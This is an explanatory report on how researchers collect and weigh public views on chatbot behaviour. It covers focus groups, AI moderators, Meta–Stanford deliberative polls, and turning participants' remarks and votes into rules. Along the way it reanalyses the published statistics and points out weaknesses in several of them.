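FHI 360, which ran the Durham study, explains in its summary *Riddle me this* that its numbers apply to each sub-population separately. The relevant number for Bergman's team is therefore two groups per sub-population, rather than the total of eight. According to Guest and colleagues, two to three groups are enough to find about 80% of the themes, while finding 90% takes three to six.

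Hennink and colleagues are more favourable to the design. They divided their participants by age and sex, and found that the most important step was to hear from every subgroup at least once. They recommend two focus groups per subgroup and saw little benefit in a third. But their subgroups were much narrower than Bergman's communities. One was younger South Asian women in one city, while Bergman's "Southeast Asian" category covers people with roots in many countries.

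FHI 360's *Exploring the parameters of “it depends”* suggests that two groups may be enough if the participants are very similar, the questions are fixed, the topic is simple and the researchers want only broad themes. Bergman's participants were not very similar, and offensive speech is not a simple topic. The two groups from each community also discussed some different dialogues, so the second only partly repeated the first.

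Two groups per community were probably enough to find each community's most common complaints. The evidence is stronger for complaints that all four communities shared, such as the lack of reliable sources, because more groups raised them. But two groups are too few to show that a community lacks a concern or cares about something more than another community does, since one talkative participant could make two communities look different. Three or four groups per community would make such comparisons more credible, and comparing subgroups within each community would take more groups still.

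### Groups that share an identity and mixed groups

Bergman's team put members of the same community together. One African American group discussed a dialogue in which the chatbot blamed the shortage of African Americans in tech on unequal access to computers and the internet. One participant called this "partly correct" but said it ignored how states gave Black schools worse services. In a mixed group, the same person might have spent their two minutes defending the point about schools, or decided not to raise it.

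People who share an identity can still have very different lives. In the women's groups, participants objected that a reply about the wage gap overlooked women who couldn't have children or chose not to. Members of a shared-identity group may also assume that everyone agrees, or hesitate to criticise their own community. One sign of this is little spoken disagreement despite widely differing private ratings.

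Mixed groups let people hear how a proposed rule would affect others, which is difficult when only one community is present. But members of a small community may say little, or become its spokespeople. Researchers can look for this by comparing how much each person speaks and checking whether those members contribute only when the moderator asks about their community.

It makes sense to hold separate groups first, to find each community's concerns, and mixed groups later, to test the draft rules. To check how much the grouping matters, organisers can randomly assign some members of each community to mixed groups from the start, give the separate and mixed groups the same scenarios, and compare the concerns they raise.

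### Dominant speakers, conformity and the moderator's influence

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that focus groups are prone to biases from group discussion. Moats and Ganguly add that the format favours the loudest participants and people who often take part in such exercises.

A transcript makes a dominant speaker easy to spot. In a group of five, an equal share is 20% of the words. If one person speaks 45% of the words and supplies half the draft rules, the ruleset mostly reflects that person's views. Bergman's method is vulnerable to this because a single participant's comment could become a provisional rule without anyone else endorsing it. A moderator can reduce the problem by calling on quieter people first and raising the reasons they gave in the survey.

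Conformity is hard to distinguish from persuasion. Suppose five people rate a reply 2, 3, 4, 6 and 6 before the discussion, and 5, 5, 6, 6 and 6 afterwards. The two who liked the reply may have had good arguments, or the others may not have wanted to be the last to object. Conformity is more likely if people can't explain their new rating, or if they return to the old one a week later. Someone who agrees aloud but gives a low rating in private may also be conforming. If groups repeatedly end up close to the first speaker's view, the speaking order is probably influencing the result, and the moderator should randomise it.

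Private second ratings, such as those Bergman's participants gave, reduce the pressure to conform but don't eliminate it, because each person has just heard what the others think. The earlier survey can introduce the opposite error, because someone who has justified a rating of 2 in writing and then defended it aloud may stick to it to appear consistent.

Moderators can lead participants to voice concerns that aren't their own. In Moats and Ganguly's session with teachers in Kolkata, the moderator asked whether Western quiz examples were a problem and, when a teacher said no, still offered to make one of them more local. A more deferential teacher might have agreed, and the researchers' worry would have appeared in the transcript as the teacher's.

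Researchers can mark each concern in the transcript as volunteered or prompted, much as Hennink's team separated codes that came from its discussion guide. If most concerns appear only after the moderator mentions them, the discussion is closer to a spoken questionnaire. A moderator who runs every group can prompt the same concern in each one, making the communities appear to agree. Splitting each community's groups between two moderators helps reveal this.

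### What the first AI moderators could do

Human moderators are expensive in exercises with hundreds of participants, so several of the teams that OpenAI funded in 2023 had chatbots run discussions. One team, the Common Ground Consortium, put members of a representative sample into video calls of three or four people with an AI facilitator. The team told Moats and Ganguly that the facilitator could be clumsy, but most participants seemed to enjoy the calls and said they had learned from them.

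The news organisation Rappler tried a text chat in the Philippines. Rappler's *Generative AI use enriching democratic consultations* describes how the team instructed ChatGPT to act as a moderator called Rai, which collected participants' views, summarised them, asked follow-up questions and suggested rules. Between September and November 2023, the team held more than a dozen consultations, some with human moderators and some with Rai.

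Moats and Ganguly report that one team found language models less effective than human moderators because they were too deferential to ask tough follow-up questions. This is a serious weakness in research on people's values. If a participant says a chatbot should be "fair" and the moderator doesn't ask what they mean, organisers won't know how to interpret the answer, because people may understand the word differently. This was one team's experience with the models of 2023, so organisers should test current models before assuming that they have the same weakness. A simple test is to count how often human and AI moderators ask what a vague answer means or point out an inconsistency.

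Designers can instruct a chatbot to be persistent, and the one used by Klingefjord and colleagues repeatedly asked people for the values behind their answers. In an exchange about the girl considering an abortion, a participant wrote that the choice should be hers. The chatbot replied that the participant seemed to value helping others make decisions that reflect their own values, and asked for a personal story. The request for a story probes further, but the summary before it gives the participant ready-made wording. An organiser can ask participants to state their value in their own words before the chatbot proposes a version.

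An AI system can also take a smaller part in a discussion by adding arguments that nobody has made. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested one such system, ArgumentBot. The bot broadened the range of arguments in discussions about AI in health care, even when participants knew it was an AI. For collecting values, the bot would be useful mainly after people have raised their own concerns. Researchers would also need to label its contributions, or they might count its arguments as the public's.

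Some people may object to an AI moderator. Inclusive AI, another of these teams, found that satisfaction with its chatbot-moderated process differed between people who already trusted AI and people who didn't. Organisers should offer a human moderator as an alternative, because people who distrust AI are among those they most need to hear from about how it should behave.

### Talking with a chatbot can shift people's stated values

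Even a well-behaved AI moderator may affect the answers. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether a short conversation with a chatbot changes which values people rank highest. They gave 200 American adults three tasks each. In each task, participants read a real dilemma posted online, such as whether to take a better-paid job in a city where a partner didn't want to live. They wrote advice to the person who posted it and then filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

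The first and third tasks involved no AI. In the second, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (50 with each) before writing advice. They exchanged at least five messages unless ten minutes ran out first. The researchers told the chatbots to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend a decision or argue for any value. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations on the same screen but could not reply.

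The questionnaire described people with various goals and asked participants how much each resembled them, from 1 to 6. The researchers subtracted each participant's average rating, so that only the relative importance of the values counted. They then calculated a score for personal focus:

(4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) / 2

Self-enhancement covers values such as achievement and power, while self-transcendence covers concern for others. A score of zero means personal and social values matter equally, and a positive score means personal values matter more.

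Before any contact with AI, all four groups leaned towards social values. After the second task, personal focus had risen more in the chatbot groups than in the group that only read. The difference was 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini (0.51, 0.46 and 0.37 standard deviations of the starting scores). The largest effect would move an average participant to about the 70th percentile. Most of the shift came from higher scores for self-enhancement, while unadjusted scores for concern for others hardly changed.

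By the end of the third task, the chatbot groups' scores differed from the control group's by −0.06 to 0.08 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The chatbot groups' scores had fallen by 0.20 to 0.27 points since the second task. Part of the gap closed because the control group, which had only read the summary, had gained another 0.11 points.

The study can't show that the chatbots' own words caused the shift. The conversations took longer than reading, with a median difference of 3.7 minutes, and required more effort, so extra reflection may be responsible. The experiment also had no human discussion partner, so it doesn't show whether a human moderator would have the same effect or push people in a different direction. The questionnaire measured broad values, whereas people in a focus group judge particular chatbot replies.

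Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who has a chatbot interview people and records their values immediately afterwards. Rahman and colleagues warn that the record may partly reflect priorities that the conversation brought to mind. Switching providers would not solve this, because all three models moved people in the same direction. A satisfaction survey would not detect the shift either, because participants' opinions of the chatbot did not predict how far their values moved.

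Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring people's values before the conversation (as Bergman's advance survey already does), collecting them separately by another method, or asking again later. An organiser who wants to use AI moderators could also randomly assign half the groups to human moderators, give every group the same scenarios, and compare the private ratings and the concerns people raise. If the two sets of groups differ, the choice of moderator has influenced the values the organiser plans to write into rules.

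## Measuring what deliberation changes

Rahman and colleagues found that people's answers shifted after a short chat with an AI. When answers change after any discussion, organisers need to know what caused the change and whether the later answer deserves more trust. Much of the evidence on AI comes from deliberative polls, a method James Fishkin developed in the late 1980s, according to the news outlet Democracy Technologies. Fishkin now directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which has run a series of these polls with Meta.

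### How a deliberative poll works

A polling company surveys a sample of the public. Some of them then receive briefing material that presents proposals with arguments for and against each. An advisory committee checks the material for balance. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups, agree on questions, and put them to a panel of experts who hold competing views. After alternating between group discussions and expert sessions, they answer the original survey again. A control group also takes the survey both times but gets no briefing and joins no discussion.

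Participants in a deliberative poll don't have to agree, because the result is their individual answers to the second survey. In the online version used for the Meta polls, software manages the queue of speakers, prompts quiet people to talk, intervenes if someone is rude, and moves the group through the agenda. Deliberative polls are better than focus groups at measuring how opinion changes, but worse at discovering new concerns, since the organisers write the proposals in advance.

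### Why the poll needs a control group

Suppose participants rate a proposal to let chatbots remember past conversations at 5.0 out of 10 before a discussion and 6.0 afterwards. It looks as though the discussion raised support by a full point. But a popular new memory feature came out between the two surveys, and the control group's rating also rose, from 5.0 to 5.7. The best estimate of the discussion's effect is the difference between the two changes:

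(6.0 − 5.0) − (5.7 − 5.0) = 0.3

Without the control group, the organiser would have overstated the effect more than threefold. The calculation, called difference-in-differences, assumes both groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had deliberated.

Something similar happened in Germany in the 2023 poll that Chang and colleagues analysed. Participants' support for making chatbots as humanlike as possible, even if users aren't told, fell by 0.69 points, which was highly statistically significant on its own. But the control group's support also fell, by 0.50 points, and the difference of 0.19 was too small to distinguish from chance.

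A control group can't show which part of the event changed people's minds, because participants read the briefing, hear the experts and talk to each other at the same event. To separate the effect of the briefing from the rest, an organiser would need a third group that reads it but doesn't discuss it.

### Four countries in October 2023

The 2023 poll was about how chatbots should treat their users. The 1,545 participants came from YouGov's volunteer panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, which Meta chose as the countries. Another 1,108 people completed both surveys as controls. Participants in each country held their own discussions in their country's language, so any agreement between countries did not come from discussion between them.

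Chang and colleagues compared the changes among participants with those in the control group on 36 proposals in each country. Of these 144 comparisons, 30 were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about seven. Some of the 30 might not remain significant after a correction for participants having talked in 166 small groups. The table shows the net changes (the participants' change minus the control group's) for six proposals on a scale from 0 to 10. Asterisks mark significant results.

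| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations even if the user is not informed | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
| Use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | +0.57* | +0.33 | +0.99* | +0.51* |
| Take information mainly from the user's national organisations | +0.30 | +1.01* | +0.13 | +0.39 |
| Be as humanlike as possible if the user is informed | +0.24 | +0.30 | +0.70* | −0.30 |
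| Present international organisations' views even if they conflict with local ones | −0.55* | −0.09 | +0.49* | −0.25 |
| Help users with relationships without the other person knowing | −0.73* | +0.45* | +0.27 | −0.27 |

Opinion on two proposals about personal data shifted in the same direction in all four countries, though no proposal in the study saw a significant change in all four. After the discussions, between 25% and 38% of participants favoured using past conversations without telling the user, and between 78% and 88% favoured it if users knew and could delete their history.

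On international organisations, Brazilian and Spanish participants moved closer together, with the Brazilian score falling from 7.5 to 6.8 and the Spanish score rising from 6.0 to 6.3. Other differences hardly changed. After deliberating, 65% of Brazilians and 32% of Germans were in favour of chatbots using people's online activity to personalise answers, a gap only slightly narrower than before. A developer who used the Brazilian result as the default for Germany would be going against most of the Germans who had a view.

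The German changes need more caution than the others. Five of Germany's eight significant changes were on the 13 proposals where participants and controls had already disagreed before the event, and all five narrowed or reversed the initial gap. Part of any large gap is usually due to chance and wouldn't recur in a second survey, so some narrowing would have happened without a discussion.

The proposal about helping with relationships shows how misleading this can be. German participants' support fell slightly, from 3.2 to 3.0, but the calculation gives a significant rise because the controls' support fell more, from 3.9 to 3.3. Brazil's largest change is more convincing. On using past conversations without telling the user, participants started 0.7 points below the controls and finished 1.8 points below them.

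Only attendees and the control group received the second survey. Surveying the roughly 2,400 invited people who did not attend would have reduced the problem, because the organisers could then have compared everyone they invited with everyone in the control group. The measured effect would be smaller, but with random assignment it would no longer depend on who was willing to attend for a weekend.

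### India and the dropout problem

In October 2024, Meta and Stanford held a similar forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports 887 participants from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. The Indian national poll that Serban describes covers the same subjects and was probably part of the forum.

In India, support for letting users select and update what an AI remembers about them rose by 17.9 percentage points, the biggest change there. Support also grew for AI that nudges users without being asked. Participants became less favourable to agents acting on their own when transparency wasn't guaranteed.

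The dropout limits what these figures can show, because only 271 people, 48% of those in the two groups, completed the final survey. If the discussion group lost people at the same rate, and those who left would not have changed their minds, the average rise across everyone who started would be about 8.5 points instead of 17.9. It could be lower still if the discussion had moved some of those who left in the opposite direction. Serban gives one completion figure for both groups combined, so it is unclear how many people the 17.9 points are based on or whether more people left one group than the other.

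The direction of the change is easier to believe than its size, because people in the four countries studied in 2023 had also moved towards user control over data. The smaller findings are much less secure. For example, the poll found no difference between men and women, but with so few people it could easily have missed a moderate one.

### The Industry-Wide Forum and a poll on AI glasses

Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for the Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025, which brought together 503 people from India and the United States to discuss AI agents. *People Shaping AI*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that academics and non-profit groups, including the Collective Intelligence Project, checked the briefing material, and that some of them also answered participants' questions as experts.

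According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, participants supported agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were more open to these riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy and needed their approval before completing an action. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

Participants in both countries preferred agents that adapt to the user's culture over standardised ones, but they wanted the agent to ask about their norms instead of guessing from their location or language. This suggests that people don't want a model to assume they share their country's typical views.

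Meta's summary describes these results in words but omits the before-and-after ratings and the control group's changes. It therefore supports claims about what participants favoured at the end, but not about how much the discussion changed their views.

More detail is available for the United States from a separate forum, held the same month, on AI glasses and other wearable devices. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that 319 Americans took part. Support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules for AI glasses rose from 63% to 80%. Opposition to glasses that record without being prompted rose from 55% to 73%.

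The analysis compares the participants with a control group only before the event, so some of these changes might have happened anyway. As a rough guide, the largest shift in the American control group in 2023 was 0.58 points, though on different questions. The average rating for workplace and school rules rose by 1.3 points, probably too much for repeated questioning alone to explain. Smaller shifts, such as the 0.3-point rise in support for people deciding for themselves in public places, could easily be noise.

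Indians also discussed wearables. A news item on Stanford's *Information Technology* page reports that the top priority for participants in both countries was control over when a device records. For public places, Americans favoured individual choice, while Indians slightly preferred to let the government make the rules. A ruleset could easily obscure the fact that the two publics agreed about what a device should do by default but not about who should have authority over it.

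### Two earlier experiments on considered judgement

A weekend of discussion is one way to get people to think beyond their first reaction. In a 2023 paper, *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested another, based on the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance. In this thought experiment, people choose the principles of a society without knowing their own place in it.

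Weidinger's team ran five studies with 2,508 participants. In one version, players gathered wood in fields where trees were either plentiful or scarce. They chose between an AI assistant that maximised the group's total harvest, mostly by helping in the richer fields, and one that gave priority to the worst-off. Some knew which kind of field they would have, and others did not.

Participants who didn't know how their choice would affect them chose to help the worst-off more often than those who knew, and more often explained their choice in terms of fairness. They were also more likely to stick with it in a later round, after learning how it would affect them. That later round tested the choice against self-interest, which makes the experiment more informative than a before-and-after comparison.

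The veil of ignorance suits questions about dividing benefits, but it would work badly for many questions in this field. For example, a devout person may want a chatbot to respect her faith when she asks about abortion. If she has to imagine not knowing her religion, the procedure removes the concern researchers want to hear about.

Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, tested AI-written group statements in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of small groups in Britain privately wrote their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted several statements meant to express what the group had in common, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The members criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it. The whole project had 5,734 participants. In a direct comparison, people preferred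 the AI's statements to those of human mediators by 56% to 44%. Group members' views also moved closer together.

This is faster than a deliberative poll and gives the organiser a text that could become a rule. But the system picks statements for their predicted appeal, so agreement may come from skilful wording. If half a group wants a chatbot to discourage abortion and the other half wants it to support the woman's choice, both may accept that it should "respond with care", which doesn't tell a developer how the chatbot should reply.

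Members of the team later discussed the method in the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay on AI mediation. They think it could allow many more people to take part while keeping the exchange of views meaningful, but say it needs further testing.

### Do people know more afterwards?

The usual argument for trusting views after deliberation is that participants have learned something. In the 2023 poll, the share who knew what a chatbot "hallucination" is (a false answer presented as fact) rose by 7 percentage points in Brazil and by 16 to 21 points in the other countries. Participants also answered "don't know" less often. In the American discussions, the share with no view on whether a chatbot with an entertaining personality should refuse other kinds of question fell from 24% to 13%.

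But much of the learning was shallow. In the American poll on wearables, the share who could describe "frontier AI", the most advanced systems, rose from 51% to 79%, but the share who knew what kind of data language models use rose only from 12% to 13%. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab itself concludes that deliberation clarified definitions without necessarily improving people's understanding of how AI works. Knowing the definitions may be enough to judge whether a device should record strangers, but it is a weaker basis for rules that depend on how a model works, such as which sources it should draw on.

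Better-considered views should also be more consistent, and two proposals from 2023 allow a rough test of this. One would let informed users use chatbots in any way they like, "including romantic relationships". The other would let all users, informed or not, interact with chatbots in any legal way. The second permits almost everything the first does, and more, so anyone who opposes the first should generally oppose the second too. Yet people in every country rated the second higher, presumably because it doesn't mention romance.

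Averaged over the four countries, the gap between the two ratings fell from 1.7 points to 1.2 among participants and from 1.4 to 1.1 among the controls. Answering the survey a second time seems to have produced much of the improvement. This is only one pair of questions, but organisers could easily include several such pairs to test whether discussion makes people's views more coherent.

### Do the new views last?

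The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab hopes that its polls will give companies "durable steers". The Meta forums can't yet show whether changes in opinion last, because participants were surveyed only twice. A third survey several months later would show whether participants had kept their new views or returned to their earlier ones.

Another of Fishkin's projects, America in One Room, offers some evidence that a weekend of deliberation can have lasting effects. It brought together more than 500 registered American voters in 2019. A year later, participants differed from a control group in how they intended to vote and whether they voted. The researchers attributed this to greater political engagement. But voting in a presidential election is very different from holding an opinion about chatbots, which most people have little reason to think about again.

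### Conformity and group polarisation

Participants may also change their answers to fit in, or because people who lean one way tend to lean further that way after talking together, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls group polarisation. In a 2005 experiment in Colorado, he and two colleagues had small groups from a liberal city and a conservative one discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The liberal groups became more liberal, the conservative groups became more conservative, and views within each group became more alike.

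Fishkin replies that deliberative polls are designed to prevent this. The groups are mixed, the briefing gives both sides, and participants answer the final survey privately. Robert Luskin, Fishkin and two colleagues tested this claim in *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), using 21 deliberative polls. For each of 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue, they checked whether members' views had become more alike, moved towards the nearer extreme, or moved towards the views of socially advantaged members. They found no strong or regular pattern of any of these. Views became slightly more alike and, on average, moved slightly towards the middle. Two of the researchers had a stake in the method, but the number of groups makes this much stronger evidence than the Colorado experiment.

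The 2023 AI poll fits this pattern less well. Twenty-eight of its 30 significant changes were on the 0-to-10 scale. Relative to the control group, participants moved further in the direction their country already leaned in 20 of these, back towards the middle in five, and across the middle in three. National averages can't show what happened inside the groups, and a good argument can strengthen a view that most people already hold. Still, the result is a reason to repeat the group-by-group analysis for polls on AI.

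People's experience with chatbots may also matter. In Brazil, people who had used chatbots and people who hadn't generally moved closer together in their views, mostly because the non-users became more favourable. The non-users may have learned from people who knew the technology, or deferred to them.

### Framing by the organisers

Comparing participants with a control group does not correct for a slanted briefing, because the control group never sees the briefing. If the briefing makes a proposal sound safer than it is, the resulting change in participants' views looks the same as an effect of good deliberation.

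In all ten national Meta polls for which the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab gives figures, from 2023 to 2025, participants viewed AI's effect on their lives more favourably after the event than before. The increases ranged from 1 point in South Africa to 12 in Turkey. Meta, which sells AI, co-organised these events, and in 2023 the committee that checked the briefings also supplied many of the experts.

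The rise in support may have innocent explanations. The 2023 event led some participants to try a chatbot for the first time, and they may have liked it. Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues found a similar rise in an earlier deliberative poll on using AI for parole, welfare and refugee placement. According to Stanford CDDRL, participants were more supportive overall of AI in such decisions after learning about these uses. But Fishkin and a colleague from his lab were also involved in that poll, so it isn't fully independent. Opposition to always-recording glasses also grew, which shows that participants didn't simply approve whatever was on offer.

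Participants can give some warning of bias. In the American poll on wearables, 20% agreed that the discussion platform had sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions, and more than 90% said it had given everyone a chance to take part. A more direct test would be to have critics of the industry write a second briefing and give each version to a random half of the groups. If the two halves reach different conclusions, the difference measures the effect of the framing, and the organiser should not present either result as the public's considered view.

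### How much weight considered views deserve

Deliberation probably gives better evidence on unfamiliar questions, such as whether an AI agent should need approval before it spends money, where many people start without an opinion and a few facts make a difference. The case for deliberation is weaker on matters such as sex, religion or family, where people often have settled convictions. If they change their answers, they may have heard a new argument, or they may have found it awkward to defend their view to strangers.

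Even with better data, people could still object that most of the public took no part in the discussion. A rule that makes sense after hours of explanation may annoy or alarm someone seeing it for the first time. But some first reactions come from people who had never thought about the question.

Choosing between the results from before and after deliberation often makes no difference. Large majorities in all four countries wanted users to be informed and able to delete their history, both before and after the discussions. The choice matters on questions such as whether chatbots should be as humanlike as possible if users know what they are talking to. In Spain, 46% of participants favoured this before deliberating and 62% afterwards, and the control group's small rise explains little of the increase. A developer who wants to adopt the later figure should publish both, check after a few months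 whether the later one has held, and explain to the Spanish public why a majority that appeared only after the discussion should decide the default.

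## Turning what people said into rules

In the Meta polls, participants rated proposals the organisers had written. When people speak or write in their own words, someone has to turn their remarks into a few dozen rules that a developer can use. Researchers have coded transcripts by hand, let participants vote on one another's statements, and had a chatbot interview people about their values. More recently, they have given much of the work to language models. All these methods merge, reword or drop some of what people said, so the rules can misrepresent the participants even if the sample and the discussion were sound.

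### Coding transcripts by hand

Two researchers on Bergman's team took notes during the focus groups, then separately sorted the participants' statements into four kinds: comments that a reply was appropriate, comments that it was inappropriate, suggestions for a better reply, and comments on the session itself. They drafted provisional rules from the complaints and suggestions. For example, when a participant said that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean", the researchers wrote that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user.

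Praise did not lead to rules, so a ruleset made this way mostly records what went wrong in the dialogues and may omit behaviour that everyone liked. A developer could then train that behaviour away without breaking any rule.

The two researchers next compared their drafts and agreed on wording. If only one of them had found a rule, they kept it. This made them less likely to overlook a concern, but it also meant that a rule could depend on one researcher's reading of one remark. Finally, they merged similar rules from different sessions, as in this example:

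| Source | Wording |
|---|---|
| Latina/o/x group | "Chatbot should not make assumptions about users and their preferences" |
| Women's group | "Chatbot should not make too many assumptions of user or wants of user" |
| Southeast Asian group | "Chatbot should not assume the user's preferences" |
| Merged rule (paraphrased) | The chatbot should assume nothing about the user's identity, preferences or intentions that the user has not stated |

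The merged rule is clearer than the drafts but stricter than some of them. It forbids all assumptions, while the women's group objected to "too many." Taken literally, it would stop a chatbot from assuming that someone who writes in Spanish wants an answer in Spanish. The Latina/o/x and Southeast Asian drafts could be read the same way, but the women's draft left room for reasonable guesses like that.

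The process produced 38 rules. Four outside experts, one for each community, then compared the rules with the remarks behind them. A second review covered safety practice, law and human rights, but Bergman and colleagues left its suggestions out of the ruleset because its reviewers were not meant to defer to the participants. Keeping the original remarks next to the rules is the most useful part for other organisers to copy, because it lets an outsider see where a rule came from and object to the interpretation.

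### Checking whether coders agree

Intercoder agreement measures how often people who label the same text separately choose the same label. Suppose two coders read 100 remarks and mark the ones that ask for impartiality. Both mark 15 remarks, neither marks 70, the first coder alone marks 5 and the second alone marks 10. They agree on 85% of the remarks. But two coders who marked 20% and 25% of the remarks at random would agree on 65% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

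(0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57

A low kappa usually means that the categories are vague or overlap. Bergman and colleagues used categories to compare their ruleset with those of developers, and their two coders repeated the work until they had resolved every disagreement, so their final agreement was necessarily complete. Their level of agreement before they talked would be more informative, but it is not in the article's main text.

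Even a high kappa does not show that the coders understood the participants, because two colleagues can share a misreading. *CALMA* (Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) avoided this problem by having participants do the coding. In its pilot, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and professionals from India considered a chatbot that helps people learn history. They talked with a model about subjects of their choice, labelled the values they saw in its answers, grouped the labels, and discussed which ones mattered most.

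The labels for a single answer about Thanksgiving ranged from "factual" and "dry" to "racially biased" and "American viewpoint". Both groups often used the word "bias", but the Indian group mostly meant religious and colonial bias, while the MIT group was more concerned with race and cultural framing. Counting the labels would have made the groups appear to share a concern.

Participants need training for this work. Some early labels, such as "introduction" and "summary", described parts of an answer instead of values. Soni and colleagues did not recruit representative groups. They also did not compare the participants' coding with a researcher's coding of the same conversations, so the pilot does not show how much researchers would have misread.

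### How the community rules compare with developers' rules

Bergman and colleagues used ten categories to sort their own rules and the developers' rulesets for Claude, Sparrow (a 2022 Google DeepMind research chatbot) and Llama 2 (a 2023 Meta model). Some rules received more than one label, so the percentages are shares of all the labels.

| Category | Community rules | Claude, 2023 | Sparrow, 2022 | Llama 2, 2023 |
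|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Helpful | 19% | 5% | 17% | 7% |
| Humble | 13% | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| Considerate | 13% | 16% | 4% | 0% |
| Factual | 11% | 2% | 8% | 7% |
| Honest | 11% | 16% | 21% | 0% |
| Harmless | 11% | 31% | 38% | 73% |
| Formal | 2% | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| Respects rights | 0% | 11% | 0% | 13% |
| Defers to humanity | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Number of labels | 47 | 82 | 24 | 15 |

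The gap in impartiality depends partly on how the coders defined their categories. Their example of an impartiality rule is a community rule against showing prejudice towards racial, ethnic, cultural or religious groups. Claude's 2023 ruleset also included a rule to prefer the least discriminatory answer, but the coders defined respecting rights to include freedom from discrimination. Two rules with much the same effect could therefore fall into different categories, and Claude's 0% for impartiality does not mean that its ruleset had no rules about equal treatment.

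Even after allowing for this, the community rules called for several perspectives on political and social issues, and Claude's ruleset had no close equivalent. But the percentages measure how much of each document is about a subject, not how important the subject was to the people who wrote it. For example, a developer could write one absolute rule against helping with weapons and ten minor rules about tone. Anthropic has also replaced this ruleset, so the table does not describe Claude's current rules.

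### Differences between the communities

Bergman and colleagues also describe differences between the four communities. For example, they report that the Latina/o/x groups prioritised impartiality and the women's groups emphasised consideration. However, these comparisons use only 21 to 30 labels per community. Impartiality accounted for 24% of the Latina/o/x labels (five labels) and 14% of the women's (three labels).

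A chi-square test checks whether such differences are larger than chance would produce. For each category and community, it compares the actual number of labels with the number expected if all four communities had the same mix of concerns, then adds up (actual − expected)² / expected. For a table of this size, chance alone would give an average total of 21. The published counts give 11.1, and chance would produce a larger total about 96% of the time.

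The test is approximate because many counts are small and a rule that came up in several communities counts once for each. It found no evidence that the communities had different priorities. Even the most striking contrast, four labels for consideration among women and none in the Latina/o/x groups, would arise by chance about one time in nine. The researchers would need about 260 labels per community to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 24% and 14%.

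The individual rules are more informative than these percentages. Latina/o/x participants objected to the term "illegal aliens", and African American participants did not want a chatbot to infer race from skin colour. A developer can act on either objection without knowing how common it is. But the communities discussed different dialogues, so when only one community raised an objection, the others may not have had occasion to raise it.

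The main weakness of hand coding is that researchers decide which remarks become rules, and the ruleset does not show how many people would support each one.

### Voting on statements

Voting provides that missing information. In Collective Constitutional AI, Huang and colleagues used a modified version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. In pilots without examples, participants were often confused and proposed unsuitable rules, so the team began with 21 statements of its own, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's ruleset. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could add one, which reduced duplicates and nonsense.

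The 1,002 participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of 38 votes per person. The paper gives this average as 34, but that is the number of votes per submitted statement.

Moderation removed three-quarters of the submitted statements, leaving 275. The team cut duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant statements, and statements too badly phrased to understand. It reworded others, such as "Never sexually harass", which it changed to say that the AI should never sexually harass users. It also removed statements that a ruleset could not put into effect, such as one saying that the AI should report illegal activity. That made sense for a chatbot that could only write text, but it also removed a question about privacy and policing. Moderators who reject this many statements should publish them with a reason for each.

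### Group-aware consensus

A simple majority vote would let a large group overrule a small one. To prevent this, Polis looks for groups of people who vote alike. It places each participant on a two-dimensional map according to their votes, so that people with similar votes are close together, and then divides the map into clusters. Huang's team found two opinion groups. It scored each statement by group-aware consensus (GAC), which multiplies the estimated shares who agree in each group:

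GAC = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_G

Here p₁ is the share of the first group that agrees, and G is the number of groups. Suppose everyone in a group that makes up 70% of participants supports a statement, but only 20% of the other group does. The statement has a 76% majority overall but scores only 1.00 × 0.20 = 0.20. A statement supported by 85% of each group scores 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72.

Scores from exercises with different numbers of groups are not directly comparable. A statement supported by 85% of people in each group scores 0.44 if there are five groups, but would score higher if there were fewer. Analysts can correct for this by taking the G-th root of the score, where G is the number of groups, which gives 0.85 however many groups there are.

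The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with exactly 85% support in both groups would have just missed it. With five opinion groups, the same cut-off would have required about 94% support in every group. Huang and colleagues set the cut-off, rather than the public. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's ruleset and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They wanted the two constitutions to be similar in length and density, partly to make it likely that Anthropic's existing training method would work.

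Chance probably decided the outcome for some statements near the cut-off. If the votes had been spread evenly over the 275 statements, about 139 people would have voted on each. With 70 voters from each group and 85% support in both, the margin of error on the score is about ±0.10. The median score was 0.70, so many statements may have been too close to the cut-off for the votes to show which side they belonged on.

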